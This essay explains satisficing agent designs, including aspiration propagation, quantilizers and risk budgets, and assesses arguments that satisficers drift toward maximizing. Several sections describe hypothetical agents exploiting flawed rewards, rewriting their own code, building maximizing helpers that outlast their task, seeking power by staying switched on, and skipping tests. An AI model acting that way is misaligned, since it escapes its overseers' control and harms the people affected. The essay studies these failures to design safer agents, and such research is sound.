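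An agent whose standards conflict may not be able to find every conflict. A project with 500 decisions has 124,750 pairs to compare. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes a similar problem with beliefs. Nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency, and some philosophers conclude that complete consistency is the wrong standard for people. In a long project, looking for the conflicts that do the most harm is probably more sensible than trying to find them all.

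In more recent comments on Shah's post, one commenter argued that training would eliminate preferences for going round in circles, because it grades AI systems on later results. Another replied that this argument relies on training to give systems a reason to care about outcomes, and that coherence alone would not be enough. The second commenter has the stronger argument, and the kind of grading also matters for satisficing. Pass-or-fail grading doesn't reward a surplus, but it does reward a higher chance of passing. Such training might therefore produce something closer to type (c), which checks endlessly, than to an agent that accepts 90%.

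### A finish line and a budget

In many projects, the global element can be just a completion condition and a budget of permitted slack. If the builder wants a 90% chance that all ten stages work, the budget is ten percentage points of risk. The builder can allow each stage one point, or allow a difficult stage five and divide the other five among the remaining nine. The chance that at least one stage fails is never greater than the sum of the separate risks, so the budget holds even if the failures are linked. The builder doesn't need to rank all the possible houses to do this.

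The agent does have to carry its risk budget forward. Suppose that before each of ten stages, it checks only that its plan for the remaining stages has a 90% chance of success. It can do any stage perfectly, but that takes more effort. So it plans to do the first stage with 90% reliability and the other nine perfectly, which is good enough. If the first stage works, the agent no longer counts that risk and makes the same kind of plan for the second. By the end, it has done every stage with 90% reliability, and its chance of getting through all ten was only 35%, even though each plan had a 90% chance of success when the agent adopted it. An agent that kept a record of the risks it had taken would have seen that the first stage used up the whole budget.

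This is still a context-invariant objective, because it sorts all outcomes into those that finish within budget and those that don't. But two agents with this ranking can behave very differently. One looks for the plan with the highest chance of finishing, which makes it an agent of type (c), and keeps checking for as long as checking helps. The other stops looking once it finds a plan that uses no more than ten points of risk.

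A fuller ranking is more useful when a project has several budgets and one of them runs out. A builder with three weeks to spare and no money left can't finish under separate limits, even if the owner would wait two weeks longer for a cheaper roof. The builder can give up or lower one of the targets, as Selten's decision makers do. But the builder needs some idea of which trade-offs the owner would accept to decide which target to lower and by how much.

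## How can one target be carried through every step of a plan?

A builder who wants a 90% chance that all ten stages work has to adjust the standard for later stages as earlier ones finish. Dima and colleagues designed an algorithm that makes such adjustments automatically. The user sets a target range for the whole task, and at each step the agent converts it into targets for whatever may come next. This method, called aspiration propagation, makes the agent a satisficer of type (d), which keeps the expected total inside a range.

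The total is the sum of what the agent's steps add to or subtract from some quantity, such as a client's body mass or the planet's average temperature. A higher total isn't necessarily better, because the user may want the quantity to end up near a particular value.

### Working out what is possible

Before its first step, the agent calculates a feasible range for every situation, from the lowest to the highest expected total that it can still bring about from there. It starts at the end of the task, where nothing more can change and the range is just 0, and works backwards with two rules:

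range of an action = average, over the situations it may lead to, of (immediate change + range of that situation)

range of a situation = from the lowest value in any available action's range to the highest

*Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* illustrates this with a robot that shops for apples. The robot can walk to the market, stay at home, or take public transport, which has a 2/3 chance of getting there before closing time. At the market, it buys one or two packs of three apples.

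| Situation or action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total |
|---|---|---|
| At the market | 3 | 6 |
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Start of the day | 0 | 6 |

The robot can meet any target between 0 and 6, and none outside that range. A trivial way to hit a target on average is to toss a weighted coin at the start and then either maximize or minimize for the whole task. But an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate might then choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Most of the algorithm is therefore designed to find less extreme ways of hitting the right average.

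### Why the target has to change with luck

Suppose that the target is 5, and an action leads with equal chance to one of two situations. In the unlucky one, the feasible range is 0 to 4, and in the lucky one it is 4 to 8. The action itself earns nothing, so its range is 2 to 6. The agent finds the relative position of its target in that range and keeps the same position in whichever situation follows:

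position = (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75

target in the unlucky situation = 0 + 0.75 × 4 = 3

target in the lucky situation = 4 + 0.75 × 4 = 7

The two targets average 5, and the agent doesn't have to maximize in either situation.

An agent that aims for 5 in every situation does worse. In the unlucky situation it can't reach 5, so it does everything it can and gets 4. In the lucky situation it gets 5 and stops. Its average is 4.5, so it misses its target and also has to maximize half the time. It maximizes only because its target isn't adjusted for luck, not because its aspirations have risen or it wants more than 5.

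Other pairs of targets also average 5, but some give the agent less freedom. With 4 and 6, it would have to maximize in the unlucky situation, and with 2 and 8, it would have to maximize in the lucky one.

The same rule solves the builder's problem with risk. The builder counts a finished project as 1 and a failed one as 0, so the expected total is the chance of success, and the target is 0.9. If the first stage is only 90% reliable, the best expected total after choosing it is 0.9, which puts the target at the top of the range. If that stage works, the target for the other nine stages becomes 1, and the builder has to do them perfectly. With a first stage that is 99% reliable, the target for the rest would be about 0.909, which leaves some slack. An agent that uses up its slack early has to maximize later, even if its original target was modest.

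After good luck, the agent aims for 7 even though the user only wanted 5, whereas a person who needs 5 would probably relax at that point. Aiming for 7 makes sense if the task recurs and the surpluses make up for the shortfalls, as with a household that buys apples every week. In a one-off project, the extra 2 may be useless. The user should then ask for a high enough probability of reaching 5, which the algorithm can also handle, instead of an average of 5.

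### How the agent chooses an action

With one quantity and a single number as the target, each step of the basic algorithm goes as follows:

1. Give every available action a target, which is the current target if the action's range contains it and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
2. Pick one action whose target is at or below the current one, and one whose target is at or above it.
3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current target.
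4. Carry out the chosen action, see which situation follows, and give it a target at the same relative position in its range.

If the shopping robot has a target of 2.5 apples, it can choose randomly between walking, with a target of 3, and staying at home, with a target of 0. It walks with probability 5/6 and, if it does, buys one pack. It could also always take public transport, since 2.5 lies within the range for that option. If it then reaches the market, its target becomes 3.75, so it buys a second pack a quarter of the time. Both plans average 2.5 apples, but the robot can bring home six only if it takes public transport.

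The guarantee holds because the targets average out in both conversions, from situations to actions and from actions to the situations they lead to. At the end of the task the target is 0, which the agent can't miss. So the agent meets its target on average one step before the end, then two steps before, and so on back to the start. This only works if the first target is feasible and the agent's model of the task is correct.

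Dima and colleagues' full algorithm replaces the single number with a range, or with a region if there are several quantities. For example, a user could ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent never combines the quantities into one score, because the target region already includes the trade-offs the user accepts. The feasible regions can have complicated shapes, so the agent approximates them with simple ones, such as triangles for two quantities. The computation needed for planning then grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations.

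A range also gives the agent more freedom. It can choose a first action by any method, then mix in a second only as often as needed to keep the expected result inside the range. An agent with a range of 9 to 11 can therefore still sometimes take an action that is certain to yield 20.

### What to do with the freedom

A maximizer usually has one best plan or a few equally good ones, but an agent with a target range has many acceptable plans, so its designer can add criteria for choosing among them. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the total from varying much, or that resemble what people usually do in the same situation. Another of their criteria, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to or broke down. They advise against strictly minimizing any of these, since the agent would then be optimizing again, this time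 for the safety criteria. Instead, their agent is just less likely to choose actions with worse safety scores.

Good criteria are hard to find, even for simple tasks. Suppose an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. An even plan would be to harvest two a day. One sensible-looking rule is to choose the harvest that puts the current target closest to the middle of the action's feasible range, so that the agent never has to go to an extreme later. Another is to keep each day's harvest as close to zero as the target allows.

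| Rule | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the target near the middle of the range | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep each day's harvest small | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Both rules are meant to produce moderate behavior, but they make the agent harvest as much as it can on two days of the week. They fail because they account for only one step ahead. Disordering potential accounts for the whole future, but it protects only against the kind of harm it measures.

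### When a satisficer loses its license to maximize

If the top of the target range is the highest feasible total, the agent starts as a satisficer of type (b), which accepts anything above a floor and is free to maximize. Dima and colleagues point out that the agent may later stop being this type.

Suppose that the floor is 4, and an action leads with equal chance to situations with ranges of 0 to 1 and 4 to 11. The action's range is again 2 to 6, so the target range is 4 to 6. The agent takes the middle of the target range, which is 5, and converts it as before into 0.75 and 9.25. It then places a copy of the target range around each of these points and shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit:

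| Situation | Feasible range | Target range after shrinking | Target range after rescaling both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Lucky | 4 to 11 | 8.25 to 10.25 | 7.5 to 11 |

In the lucky situation, the target range now stops at 10.25, although the agent could reach 11. An agent that was free to maximize at the start no longer is. This happens when a situation's feasible range is wider than the range of the action that led to it.

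The last column shows a different rule, which rescales the two ends of the range separately. It also keeps the overall average between 4 and 6, but the top of the range is still the highest feasible total, so the agent may still maximize in both situations. Two agents with the same original goal can therefore differ later in whether they may maximize, only because they convert their targets differently. The result is encouraging for a designer who wants to prevent drift towards maximizing, but the protection comes from the shrinking rule, so a satisficer without that rule doesn't get it.

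Shrinking the range also has a drawback, because it leaves fewer acceptable plans for later steps. But some shrinking helps the agent now, since individual actions with narrow targets are easier to combine without leaving the current range. Dima and colleagues suggest a schedule that spreads the loss evenly. With ten steps and one quantity, the range loses a tenth of its original width at each step, until the agent is aiming for a single number. In a demonstration with two quantities and ten moves on a small grid, the final target was still inside the region the user had asked for.

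### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers the average total, but individual totals can vary a lot. Suppose an agent can buy one apple or none on each of two days, and its target is one apple. It could buy one and stop. But if it rescales its target for each action, instead of keeping it unchanged wherever possible, it tosses a coin each day to decide whether to buy. It then has a 25% chance of ending up with no apples and a 25% chance of ending up with two, though its average is still exactly one.

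The basic algorithm avoids this by keeping the target unchanged when it can. But if the agent picks an action whose range doesn't contain the current target, the new target is at one end of that range, and the agent has to maximize or minimize from then on. For example, the robot that walks to the market with a target of 3 apples has to buy as few as possible there. This is harmless with apples, but it means a moderate target for the whole task doesn't guarantee moderate behavior at every step.

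The method also needs a model that lists every situation, every action and the probability of each result. Few real projects come with such a model. A builder, for example, can list the stages of building a house but not everything that might go wrong with them. The agent must be able to see which situation it is in and must never return to an earlier one, although a designer can meet this last condition by treating the same place at a later time as a new situation.

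Finally, the agent still has to do some optimizing to calculate its plan. With one quantity, the ends of each feasible range are what a maximizer and a minimizer would get, so the agent has to work out both even if it never acts like either.

This would matter little if the agent always calculated the ranges correctly, but an error can change its behavior. In the example with targets of 3 and 7, suppose the agent wrongly believes that it can get up to 12 in the lucky situation, when the true maximum is 8. It then takes the action's range to be 2 to 8, with its target of 5 in the middle, so it aims for 2 if it is unlucky and 8 if it is lucky. The average is still 5, but the agent has to maximize after good luck because it overestimated the maximum.

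*Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* mentions that this dependence can be reduced by using two more moderate reference policies to define the ranges. If these policies gave ranges of 1 to 3 and 5 to 7 in the two situations, the agent would again get targets of 3 and 7, without calculating any maximum. But someone has to supply suitable policies, and the agent can only meet targets within the ranges those policies give.

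### Learning the ranges by trial and error

When there is no complete model, an agent might learn the ranges from experience. In 2023, an intern working with Jobst Heitzig, who helped design the algorithm, tried this with Q-learning. In standard Q-learning, an agent learns by trial and error to estimate how much each action will eventually earn, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The aspiration-based versions aimed for a chosen average instead. They showed promise in repeated bandit problems but did less well in more complex settings.

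The simplest version kept the same relative position at every step, such as halfway between the worst and the best action. But this position is a poor predictor of the final result. In one small example with a maximum of 20, an agent that always aims for the halfway point averages 5 instead of 10.

Another version started with a target for the whole task and subtracted whatever the agent had already earned. This doesn't account for luck, so the agent's average total can miss the target. Suppose the target is 10, and the first action earns either 15 or 1 with equal chance. If it earns 15, the agent can't give anything back, and if it earns 1, the agent goes on to earn 9 more. The total is then either 15 or 10, which averages 12.5 rather than 10.

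Rescaling the target avoids this error in theory, but the simple subtraction was more stable in the experiments, apparently because rescaling needs accurate estimates. Learning to hit a target can be harder than learning to maximize, because a maximizer can choose the best action even if all its value estimates are wrong. An agent that aims for a particular total needs accurate estimates of each action's value, and to rescale its target it also needs accurate estimates of the ends of the range.

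Early in training, the agents underestimated what they could earn, so they took the maximizing actions at the start of each episode and overshot their targets. Later they learned to compensate by avoiding rewards towards the end of each episode. Their averages came closer to the target, but only because the two kinds of extreme behavior canceled out.

A revised version learned the two ends of the range separately from the agent's own behavior. After 100,000 training steps, the policies behind these estimates had settled, but the estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling worked as well as subtraction in a bandit task and a simple boat race. Rescaling still did poorly in an empty room where the agent only had to find the exit, possibly because the two reference policies had learned about different parts of the room.

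Dima and colleagues later described preliminary learning experiments with one quantity as promising, and left further tests for later. So far, the strong results are for planning with a known model, and there is much weaker evidence that an agent can learn to do the same. Heitzig now leads SatisfIA, a project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that develops these designs and has been looking for funding.

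### Quantilizers and the length of the plan

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a different kind of non-maximizing agent. It starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one, and ranks the actions by expected utility. It picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by the base distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer chooses from the top 10%. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

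The quantilizer's safety comes from a simple bound:

probability that the quantilizer takes an action ≤ (probability under the base distribution) / q

A 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times as likely as a person to take any particular action. If actions cause harm that the utility function leaves out, the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution. The designer needs to know that people rarely take the harmful actions, but not which actions those are.

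The bound is for a single choice. If the agent quantilizes separately at each of N steps, the factors multiply:

probability of a whole sequence ≤ (its probability under the base distribution) / q^N

With q = 0.1 and ten steps, the factor is ten billion. This worst case can occur. Suppose that at each of ten steps a person has a 10% chance of taking a certain action, independently of the other steps, and that this action always has the highest expected utility. Each action looks ordinary. A person would take all ten in a row only once in ten billion attempts, but the 0.1-quantilizer does it every time. If the sequence does damage that no single step would do, the bound gives no protection.

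If the steps are independent and their harms add up, quantilizing at each step is much safer. Each step then does at most ten times as much harm as before, and so does the whole plan. The danger comes from plans whose harm depends on how the steps combine, such as many small purchases that together give the buyer control of a market.

One remedy is to quantilize over whole policies, which is how Carey (2019) applies the theory to multi-step tasks in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* The factor of 1/q then applies to the entire task, however long it is, so the sequence in the example has at most a one in a billion chance of occurring.

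But the benefit of quantilizing may shrink as the task gets longer. Suppose a person succeeds at each of 100 independent steps with probability 1/2. The person averages 50 successes, and the best 10% of attempts average about 59. With 10,000 steps, the person averages 5,000 and the best 10% of attempts average only about 5,088, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out in a long task. A quantilizer that succeeded at every step would be far more useful, but a person would almost never carry out its plan. This may partly explain Taylor's finding, reported by MIRI, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

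An agent could also choose step by step but split one factor across all the steps, much as the builder divides a risk budget. To keep the overall factor at 10 over ten steps, it would choose from the top 79% at each step, since 0.79^10 is about 0.1. Over a hundred steps, it would choose from the top 98% at each step, so it would hardly differ from the person it imitates.

Carey tested quantilizers on three multi-step control tasks where the agent's reward was flawed. In a version of the game Mountain Car, for example, the agent was supposed to reach a finish line but was rewarded for moving to the right. Ordinary reinforcement learners exploited the flaws in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than these learners at the intended tasks. But only the strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation of human players, and only in a task where a simulated robot hops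 forward. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Part of the difficulty is a shortage of data. Carey had 901 recorded attempts at Mountain Car, so the top 1% contained only nine attempts. The quantilizers learned to imitate the better attempts, so they only approximated the distribution that the theory requires. A commenter on a newsletter by the research organization Forethought called how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

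A related approach limits how far the overall pattern of situations an agent visits can differ from that of a trusted policy. This catches sequences of ordinary steps that lead to unusual situations, which a limit on each choice can miss. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives theoretical reasons to think this can prevent agents from exploiting flawed rewards, and reports success in realistic environments. The method is harder to implement than a limit on each choice.

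*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Its experiments compared three policies in small grid worlds: a safe starting policy, one that exploited the flawed reward, and one trained on the true reward. They tested whether any penalty for moving away from the safe policy would rank the policy trained on the true reward first, and in many cases none did.

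Suppose a real improvement adds 2 to the reward the agent sees and moves it a distance of 1 from the safe policy, while an exploit adds 10 and moves it a distance of 2. The agent prefers the improvement to the safe policy only if the penalty is below 2 per unit of distance, and prefers it to the exploit only if the penalty is above 8. No penalty meets both conditions, so the agent takes the exploit when the penalty is weak and stays with the safe policy when it is strong.

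## Would a satisficer that can change itself become a maximizer?

Aspiration propagation and quantilizing restrain an agent only while it keeps using them. An agent that can rewrite its own code could replace its decision rule halfway through a project. Armstrong argued in 2011 that becoming a maximizer may be the easiest option for a satisficer.

### Armstrong's argument

The agent in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* is a satisficer of type (b), which accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches its aspiration level. If U is its utility function, the argument goes as follows:

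1. A maximizer of U always makes the decision with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. In the same position, a maximizer therefore brings about at least as much expected U as a satisficer.
2. So if the satisficer has a plan that reaches its level, it can also reach the level by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the plan to its new self.
3. The plan may be complicated, but an agent that can edit its own code may find the change simple.
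4. The change is then the easier way to reach the level, so the satisficer is likely to take it.

Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless someone writes an exceptionally good ban on such changes.

He allowed one exception to step 1, which is that other agents might punish an agent for being a maximizer. A commenter gave a related reason for restraint, that trying to take over the world arouses opposition, while people may well grant modest demands. But a competent maximizer would foresee the opposition and keep its demands modest for as long as that served U better. The exception therefore matters mostly when others can tell whether an agent is a maximizer.

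Step 3 is weaker. Becoming a maximizer doesn't finish the project, because the agent still has to find a plan and carry it out. A builder who already has an acceptable plan for a house gains nothing by changing. The change is most tempting for an agent that has good reason to think it can reach its aspiration level but can't work out how.

### Being free to change and having a reason to

Even if all four steps hold, they only show that the satisficer is free to become a maximizer. An agent of type (b) has no preference between changing and staying as it is if both reach its level. One commenter asked why an agent already above its level wouldn't stay a satisficer. Armstrong replied that the change is sure to meet the requirement, while an agent content to remain a satisficer forever might never get anything done. That is a fair reply for an agent with no plan yet, but not for one already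 carrying out a good-enough plan.

Yudkowsky names this difference in *Reflective stability*. A type of agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of a successor of its own type, and reflectively stable if it would approve of no other type. A satisficer of type (b) is consistent but not stable, because it expects good-enough results from either another satisficer or a maximizer. A paperclip maximizer is stable in its goal, since it would build only other paperclip maximizers.

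This asymmetry matters in a long task. Suppose an agent makes 500 decisions, picking at random among the acceptable plans each time, and one acceptable plan in a thousand involves becoming a maximizer. The chance that it becomes one at some point is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, and afterwards it has no reason to change back. An agent that changes its own code only when it can't otherwise reach its level avoids this risk as long as the level stays within reach. The risk therefore depends largely on how the agent chooses between plans that are all good enough, which the definition of (b) leaves open.

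By 2015 Armstrong regarded this gap as the real problem. *Satisficer*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists four posts he wrote on the subject that spring. In one, an agent needs an expected utility of only 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes a single paperclip. It could just press the button, or it could first turn itself into a maximizer of U, or of many other utility functions, as long as its new self still presses the button. It could also send out a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. All of these options provide the required utility, so a designer who wants the agent to do as little as possible has to add that requirement separately.

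### A game show that seems to force the change

A commenter called BruceyB found a case where the satisficer does have a reason to change. Sally has an aspiration level of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she refuses them.

Sally knows that if she wins the toss, she will accept the 9, because 9 is enough. As a maximizer, she would refuse them. Before the toss, her prospects are therefore:

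as a satisficer: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5

as a maximizer: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9

Only the maximizer reaches 9, so Sally has to change or fall short. Armstrong added the case to his post.

But instead of becoming a maximizer in general, Sally could give herself one new rule, to refuse the first prize on this show. Her difficulty comes from applying the same target before and after the toss. Aspiration propagation would have the same effect as the rule without her having to rewrite herself, because it would lower her target from 9 to 8 after a loss and raise it to 10 after a win.

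The example also sets her level at the most that any strategy can yield. If her level were 8.8, she could commit to refusing the 9 with 60% probability. She would then average 9.6 after a win and 8.8 overall, without always taking the larger prize.

Another reply used updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole strategy in advance and sticks to it, whatever it learns later. An updateless Sally would plan from the start to refuse the 9, so she wouldn't need to rewrite herself. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer in many situations. A further reply pointed out that, unlike a maximizer, it can still use its original tie-breaking rule to choose between strategies that reach the level. If the consolation prize were 9 instead of 8, accepting the first prize would give Sally an average of 9 and refusing it would give 9.5, so she could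 do either.

Armstrong's remaining point is that an agent unable to work out every strategy in advance might become a maximizer as a precaution, in case it later meets a situation like Sally's. This argument applies better to long projects than the game show does, because nobody can plan for everything that might happen in 500 decisions. But becoming a maximizer is only one possible precaution. An agent that carries its original target forward and adjusts it for luck would also handle the game show, though it would need reasonable estimates of what it can still achieve.

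### Which satisficers would accept the change?

Becoming a maximizer looks much less attractive on some of the four readings. Suppose the aspiration level is 9 paperclips (for reading (d), the target range is 9 to 11), and the agent will later choose between 10 for certain and a 90% chance of a million, with nothing otherwise. It will take the 10 if it stays as it is, but it will take the gamble if it becomes a maximizer of expected paperclips.

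| Reading | If it stays as it is | If it becomes a maximizer | Does it accept the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) All possible outcomes satisfactory | Certain to have enough | 10% chance of nothing | No |
| (b) Expected total reaches the level | Expects 10 | Expects 900,000 | Yes, but it would also accept staying |
| (c) Maximizes capped utility | Expects 9 | Expects 8.1 | No |
| (d) Expected total stays in a range | Expects 10 | Expects 900,000 | No |

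If the million were certain, (a) and (c) would be indifferent, since a million is also enough, and only (d) would still refuse. One of Armstrong's critics made the same distinction. An agent whose utility stops rising at 9 is indifferent to the change, while one that gets no utility unless the expected number lies between 8 and 11 prefers to stay as it is. Armstrong's argument is therefore strong for (b) but fails for the others in many situations.

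An agent with several targets also complicates the argument, because it isn't obvious what its successor should maximize. A company with targets for profit and market share could lose its market share by turning itself into a profit maximizer. Armstrong addressed this by combining the targets into one number, the smaller of the two surpluses over target, and requiring its average to be above zero. That is stricter than the original pair of targets. Suppose a coin toss puts one quantity 2 above its target and the other 1 below, or the other way round. Each quantity averages 0.5 above its target, but the smaller surplus is always −1. An agent can therefore meet both original targets while failing the combined one, and a successor that maximized the combined number would pursue a different goal.

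### How far an upper bound protects

In 2017 Armstrong turned to the "doubly bounded satisficer", an agent that aims to keep its expected utility between a floor and a ceiling, as in reading (d). It generally won't turn itself into a maximizer of U, because that might push its expected utility above the ceiling.

Whether an aspiration range keeps an agent from maximizing depends on where the range is. Suppose the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and take one of them. Picking blindly averages 1/2, and always taking the larger number averages 2/3. If the agent's average has to fall in a narrow range around 1/2, it can't always take the larger number. If the range is around 2/3, it has to take the larger number almost every time, so the range's upper limit has no effect.

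*Agents that don't become maximisers* describes an agent that wants an expected value between 4 and 6. It has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, but chance removes one of them before it chooses. A maximizer would average about 8.3, which is too high. The agent can average 5 by choosing the 0 over the 5, the 5 over the 10, and the 10 over the 0, but no ranking of the three actions fits these choices. Every policy that follows a strict ranking averages less than 4 or more than 6, so the agent couldn't reach its range by maximizing any utility function that ranks the three actions strictly.

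The agent doesn't have to commit to such odd choices. It can wait to see which action is missing, take the 5 if it is available, and otherwise toss a coin to choose between 0 and 10. It then gets 5 on average in each case, so it has no reason to change itself.

However, waiting can fail if the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11. When only the 0 and the 4 are left, neither choice gets the agent above 4, so it has no reason to prefer the 4. If it takes the 0 there and averages 5 in the other two cases, its overall average is about 3.3. So before it knows which action will be missing, it has a reason to commit to taking the 4 in that case, which raises the average to about 4.7. The ceiling keeps the agent from becoming a maximizer, which would average about 8.7, but the agent still changes itself. In the comments, Armstrong called the design "highly unstable" and expected it to turn into something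 else very quickly.

Some of those changes could bring maximizing back. An agent that knows exactly what each plan yields could turn itself into a maximizer of a new function, worth 1 if the total lies in the range and 0 otherwise. If the successor later faces some uncertainty, it has the same reason as Soares's broom to keep checking. A commenter raised a similar worry about an agent that gathers resources to raise its chance of staying in range from 99.9% to 99.999%. Armstrong replied that the original agent doesn't have to do this, because its range applies to expected utility. If the range is 0.8 to 1, a 90% chance of getting 1 is enough, and it would still be enough if small doubts about the agent's sensors or calculations lowered that chance to 89%.

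He admitted nothing stops the agent from doing it either. It can follow an extreme plan as long as it adds enough deliberate inefficiency. With a range of 9 to 11 paperclips, for instance, it could accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a million, since the average is 10. Another commenter suggested setting a range for the variance as well as the average. That would exclude this gamble, whose variance is about ten million, but the agent could still use extreme means to produce exactly ten paperclips.

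A ceiling can also give an agent a reason to avoid learning things. Armstrong's example is an agent that wants its confidence in some claim to stay between 40% and 60%. If watching a video would settle the question, the agent does better not to watch it. In a long project, an agent whose forecast is within its target range might skip a test that could move the forecast outside it. An agent that can commit beforehand doesn't have this problem, since it can decide to ignore what it learns. Aspiration propagation also avoids the problem, by letting the target change with what the agent learns while keeping the overall average the same.

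### Building a maximizer instead of becoming one

Banning self-modification wouldn't solve the problem, because a satisficer could build a separate maximizer without changing its own code. Several people raised this in the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. One, who had written about it in 2009, thought it was the actual problem, since building a resource-gathering helper is often a simple and effective way to get enough of something. The helper may then keep gathering resources after the satisficer has what it needs. Another commenter noted that a machine that copies itself and makes paperclips would be very dangerous even if it were far from being a maximizer.

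Capped utility gives less protection here than in the earlier table. Suppose that an agent of type (c) with a level of 9 can do the work itself with a 95% chance of success, or use a ready-made paperclip maximizer that is 99% sure to produce at least 9. If failure means getting nothing, its expected capped utility is 8.55 if it works alone and 8.91 if it uses the maximizer, so it prefers the maximizer even though it has no use for the extra paperclips. It might prefer an equally reliable system that stops at nine, but it has no reason to wait for one if that takes longer or lowers the chance of success.

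An upper bound is useful only if it covers what the helper does. Suppose the target is 9 to 11 paperclips by Friday. A helper that makes ten by Friday and a million the following week meets the target. To rule this out, the designer has to count later production too, or include an instruction to switch the helper off. An upper bound on an agent's resource use has the same loophole if it counts only the agent's own use.

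Using a maximizing helper isn't always reckless. The bandit algorithm SELECT, for example, contains a maximizing algorithm but controls when that algorithm stops. The danger is greatest when the helper can act in ways the satisficer can't stop. Armstrong thought it would be very tricky to write a rule against building or becoming "a maximiser or something similar", partly because many useful tools search for the best answer to a small question.

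Arbital's *Other-izing* describes finding a better decision rule as an open problem. The rule would have to be reflectively stable and suit an agent with too little computing power to compare every possible action. Neither maximizing nor satisficing meets both conditions. Reading (d) with propagated targets comes closer in some respects, but the proof that it meets its target assumes that the agent keeps following the algorithm.

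### When self-change makes an agent worse

Self-modification can also lead to behavior other than maximizing. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that at first accept any plan whose expected utility is within a small margin ε of the best. Such an agent is like a satisficer of type (b) with an aspiration level just below the maximum.

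The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and values later steps less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, something worth 1 now is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that. The most it can earn in total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10. Tětek and colleagues proved that by step t, changes to its own decision rule can reduce the value of its future by as much as

largest possible loss = ε / γ^(t − 1), up to a maximum of 1 / (1 − γ)

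If ε is 0.1, the limit on the loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 1 at step 23, and the full 10 by step 45. The agent can accept a change that will ruin everything from step 45 onwards, because a loss of 10 at that point, discounted to the first step, is only about 0.097. This is less than ε, so the agent treats the plan as good enough.

This is a worst case, and the actual loss could be much smaller. In the model, the agent can also change itself without limit, and nobody corrects it. But the result still counts against the idea that a satisficer must drift towards maximizing. An agent with some slack can accept a change that makes it worse at its task, and its later self, following a different rule, may never repair the damage.

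Tětek and colleagues found no such growing loss for perfect maximizers that have slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or too much impatience. These agents lose something because of their errors, but unlike an agent that accepts slightly worse plans, they don't approve changes they judge to be worse. For a long project, it would help to apply the margin to every later stage as well as to the discounted total at the start, much as the builder needs a floor for each position.

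### Do satisficers seek power anyway?

A satisficer might cause some of the same trouble as a maximizer without changing its decision rule or building a helper. Alexander Turner argued in a November 2021 forum post that satisficers tend to seek power, and Turner and Tadepalli published the proof in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). An agent seeks power, in this sense, when it moves to situations from which it could bring about many different outcomes. Staying switched on is an example, because an agent that is shut down has only one possible future.

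Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 3 picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

| Value of dying | Value of the cherry | Value of the apple | Maximizer | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
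|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survives | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | survives | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | survives | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | survives | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | dies | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | dies | 50% |

In two of the six orders, the satisficer is more likely to survive than to die, and in the other four the chances are equal. In none is it more likely to die. (A caption in the paper gives the share that favors survival as two-thirds. That is right for the maximizer, but the paper's own numbers for the satisficer give one-third.)

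Averaged over all six orders, both agents survive two-thirds of the time. An agent that ignored the values and picked one of the three outcomes at random would survive just as often. The agents tend to survive because there are two ways to survive and only one way to die, and their desire for more utility has no effect on the average. The general theorem covers cases where a large set of outcomes contains n copies of a small one. For any starting values, at least n times as many rearrangements of those values favor the large set as favor the small one. This holds for any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, including one that minimizes expected utility.

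The theorem therefore still applies to an agent with an upper bound, even though the bound may prevent the agent from becoming a maximizer. It also covers a rule that accepts only plans with an expected utility of exactly 1. It might not apply to an agent that uses Dima and colleagues' extra safety criteria to choose between acceptable plans, because that agent no longer considers only expected utility.

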